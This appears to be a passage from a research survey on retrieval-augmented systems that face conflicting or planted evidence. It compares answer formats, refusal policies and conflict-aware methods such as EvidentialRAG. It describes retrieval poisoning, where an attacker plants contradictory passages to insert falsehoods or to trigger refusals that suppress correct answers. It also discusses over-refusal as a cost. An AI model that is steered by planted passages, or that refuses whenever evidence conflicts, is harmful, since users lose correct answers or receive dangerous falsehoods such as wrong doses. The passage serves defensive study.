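| One answer | The user misses a correct answer | The user gets either the truth or the falsehood |
| Several answers, each with its person, date or definition | The user gets every answer and knows which one applies | The user sees the falsehood beside the truth and can check both |
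| Several answers without these details | The user can't tell which answer applies | The user can't tell which answer is false |
| No answer | The user gets nothing | The attacker has suppressed a correct answer |

Giving several answers with their scope does the least harm in both cases, as long as the scope is real. No scope would make both 1963 and 1998 true, since both concern the player, so the system should choose the better-supported year or report that the sources disagree. Cattan and colleagues want a system to list compatible answers without presenting them as a debate, while Nachshoni and colleagues want it to mark real conflicts with words such as "however". The wrong form misleads the reader even if every date is correct.

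Refusing to answer is the safest way to keep ASR low, but if one contradictory passage is enough to trigger a refusal, an attacker can plant one to stop the system from answering a question. Muhamed, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) found in *RefusalBench* that even leading models struggled to judge when to refuse if the retrieved text was flawed. The main benefit of teaching models to name the type of conflict was better decisions about when to refuse (see "Training models to count independent sources").

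*EvidentialRAG* (2026) measures how far the passages support mutually exclusive claims and counts unresolved conflict as uncertainty. It answers directly if the evidence is consistent, explains the disagreement if it matters, and declines if the evidence can't support a responsible answer. For ambiguous questions, this works only if the system has already separated the subjects. If it treats 1963 and 1956 as mutually exclusive, it will report a dispute or decline to answer, even though the dates belong to two different men.

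Korn ranks a reply that presents both answers above one that presents neither, because the user sees the correct answer and a sign of doubt. Korn also notes that this ranking could reverse where a mistake would be harmful and people may act on any option they see. Listing two birth years for a celebrity does little harm, but listing a planted dose of a medicine alongside the correct one could do serious harm.
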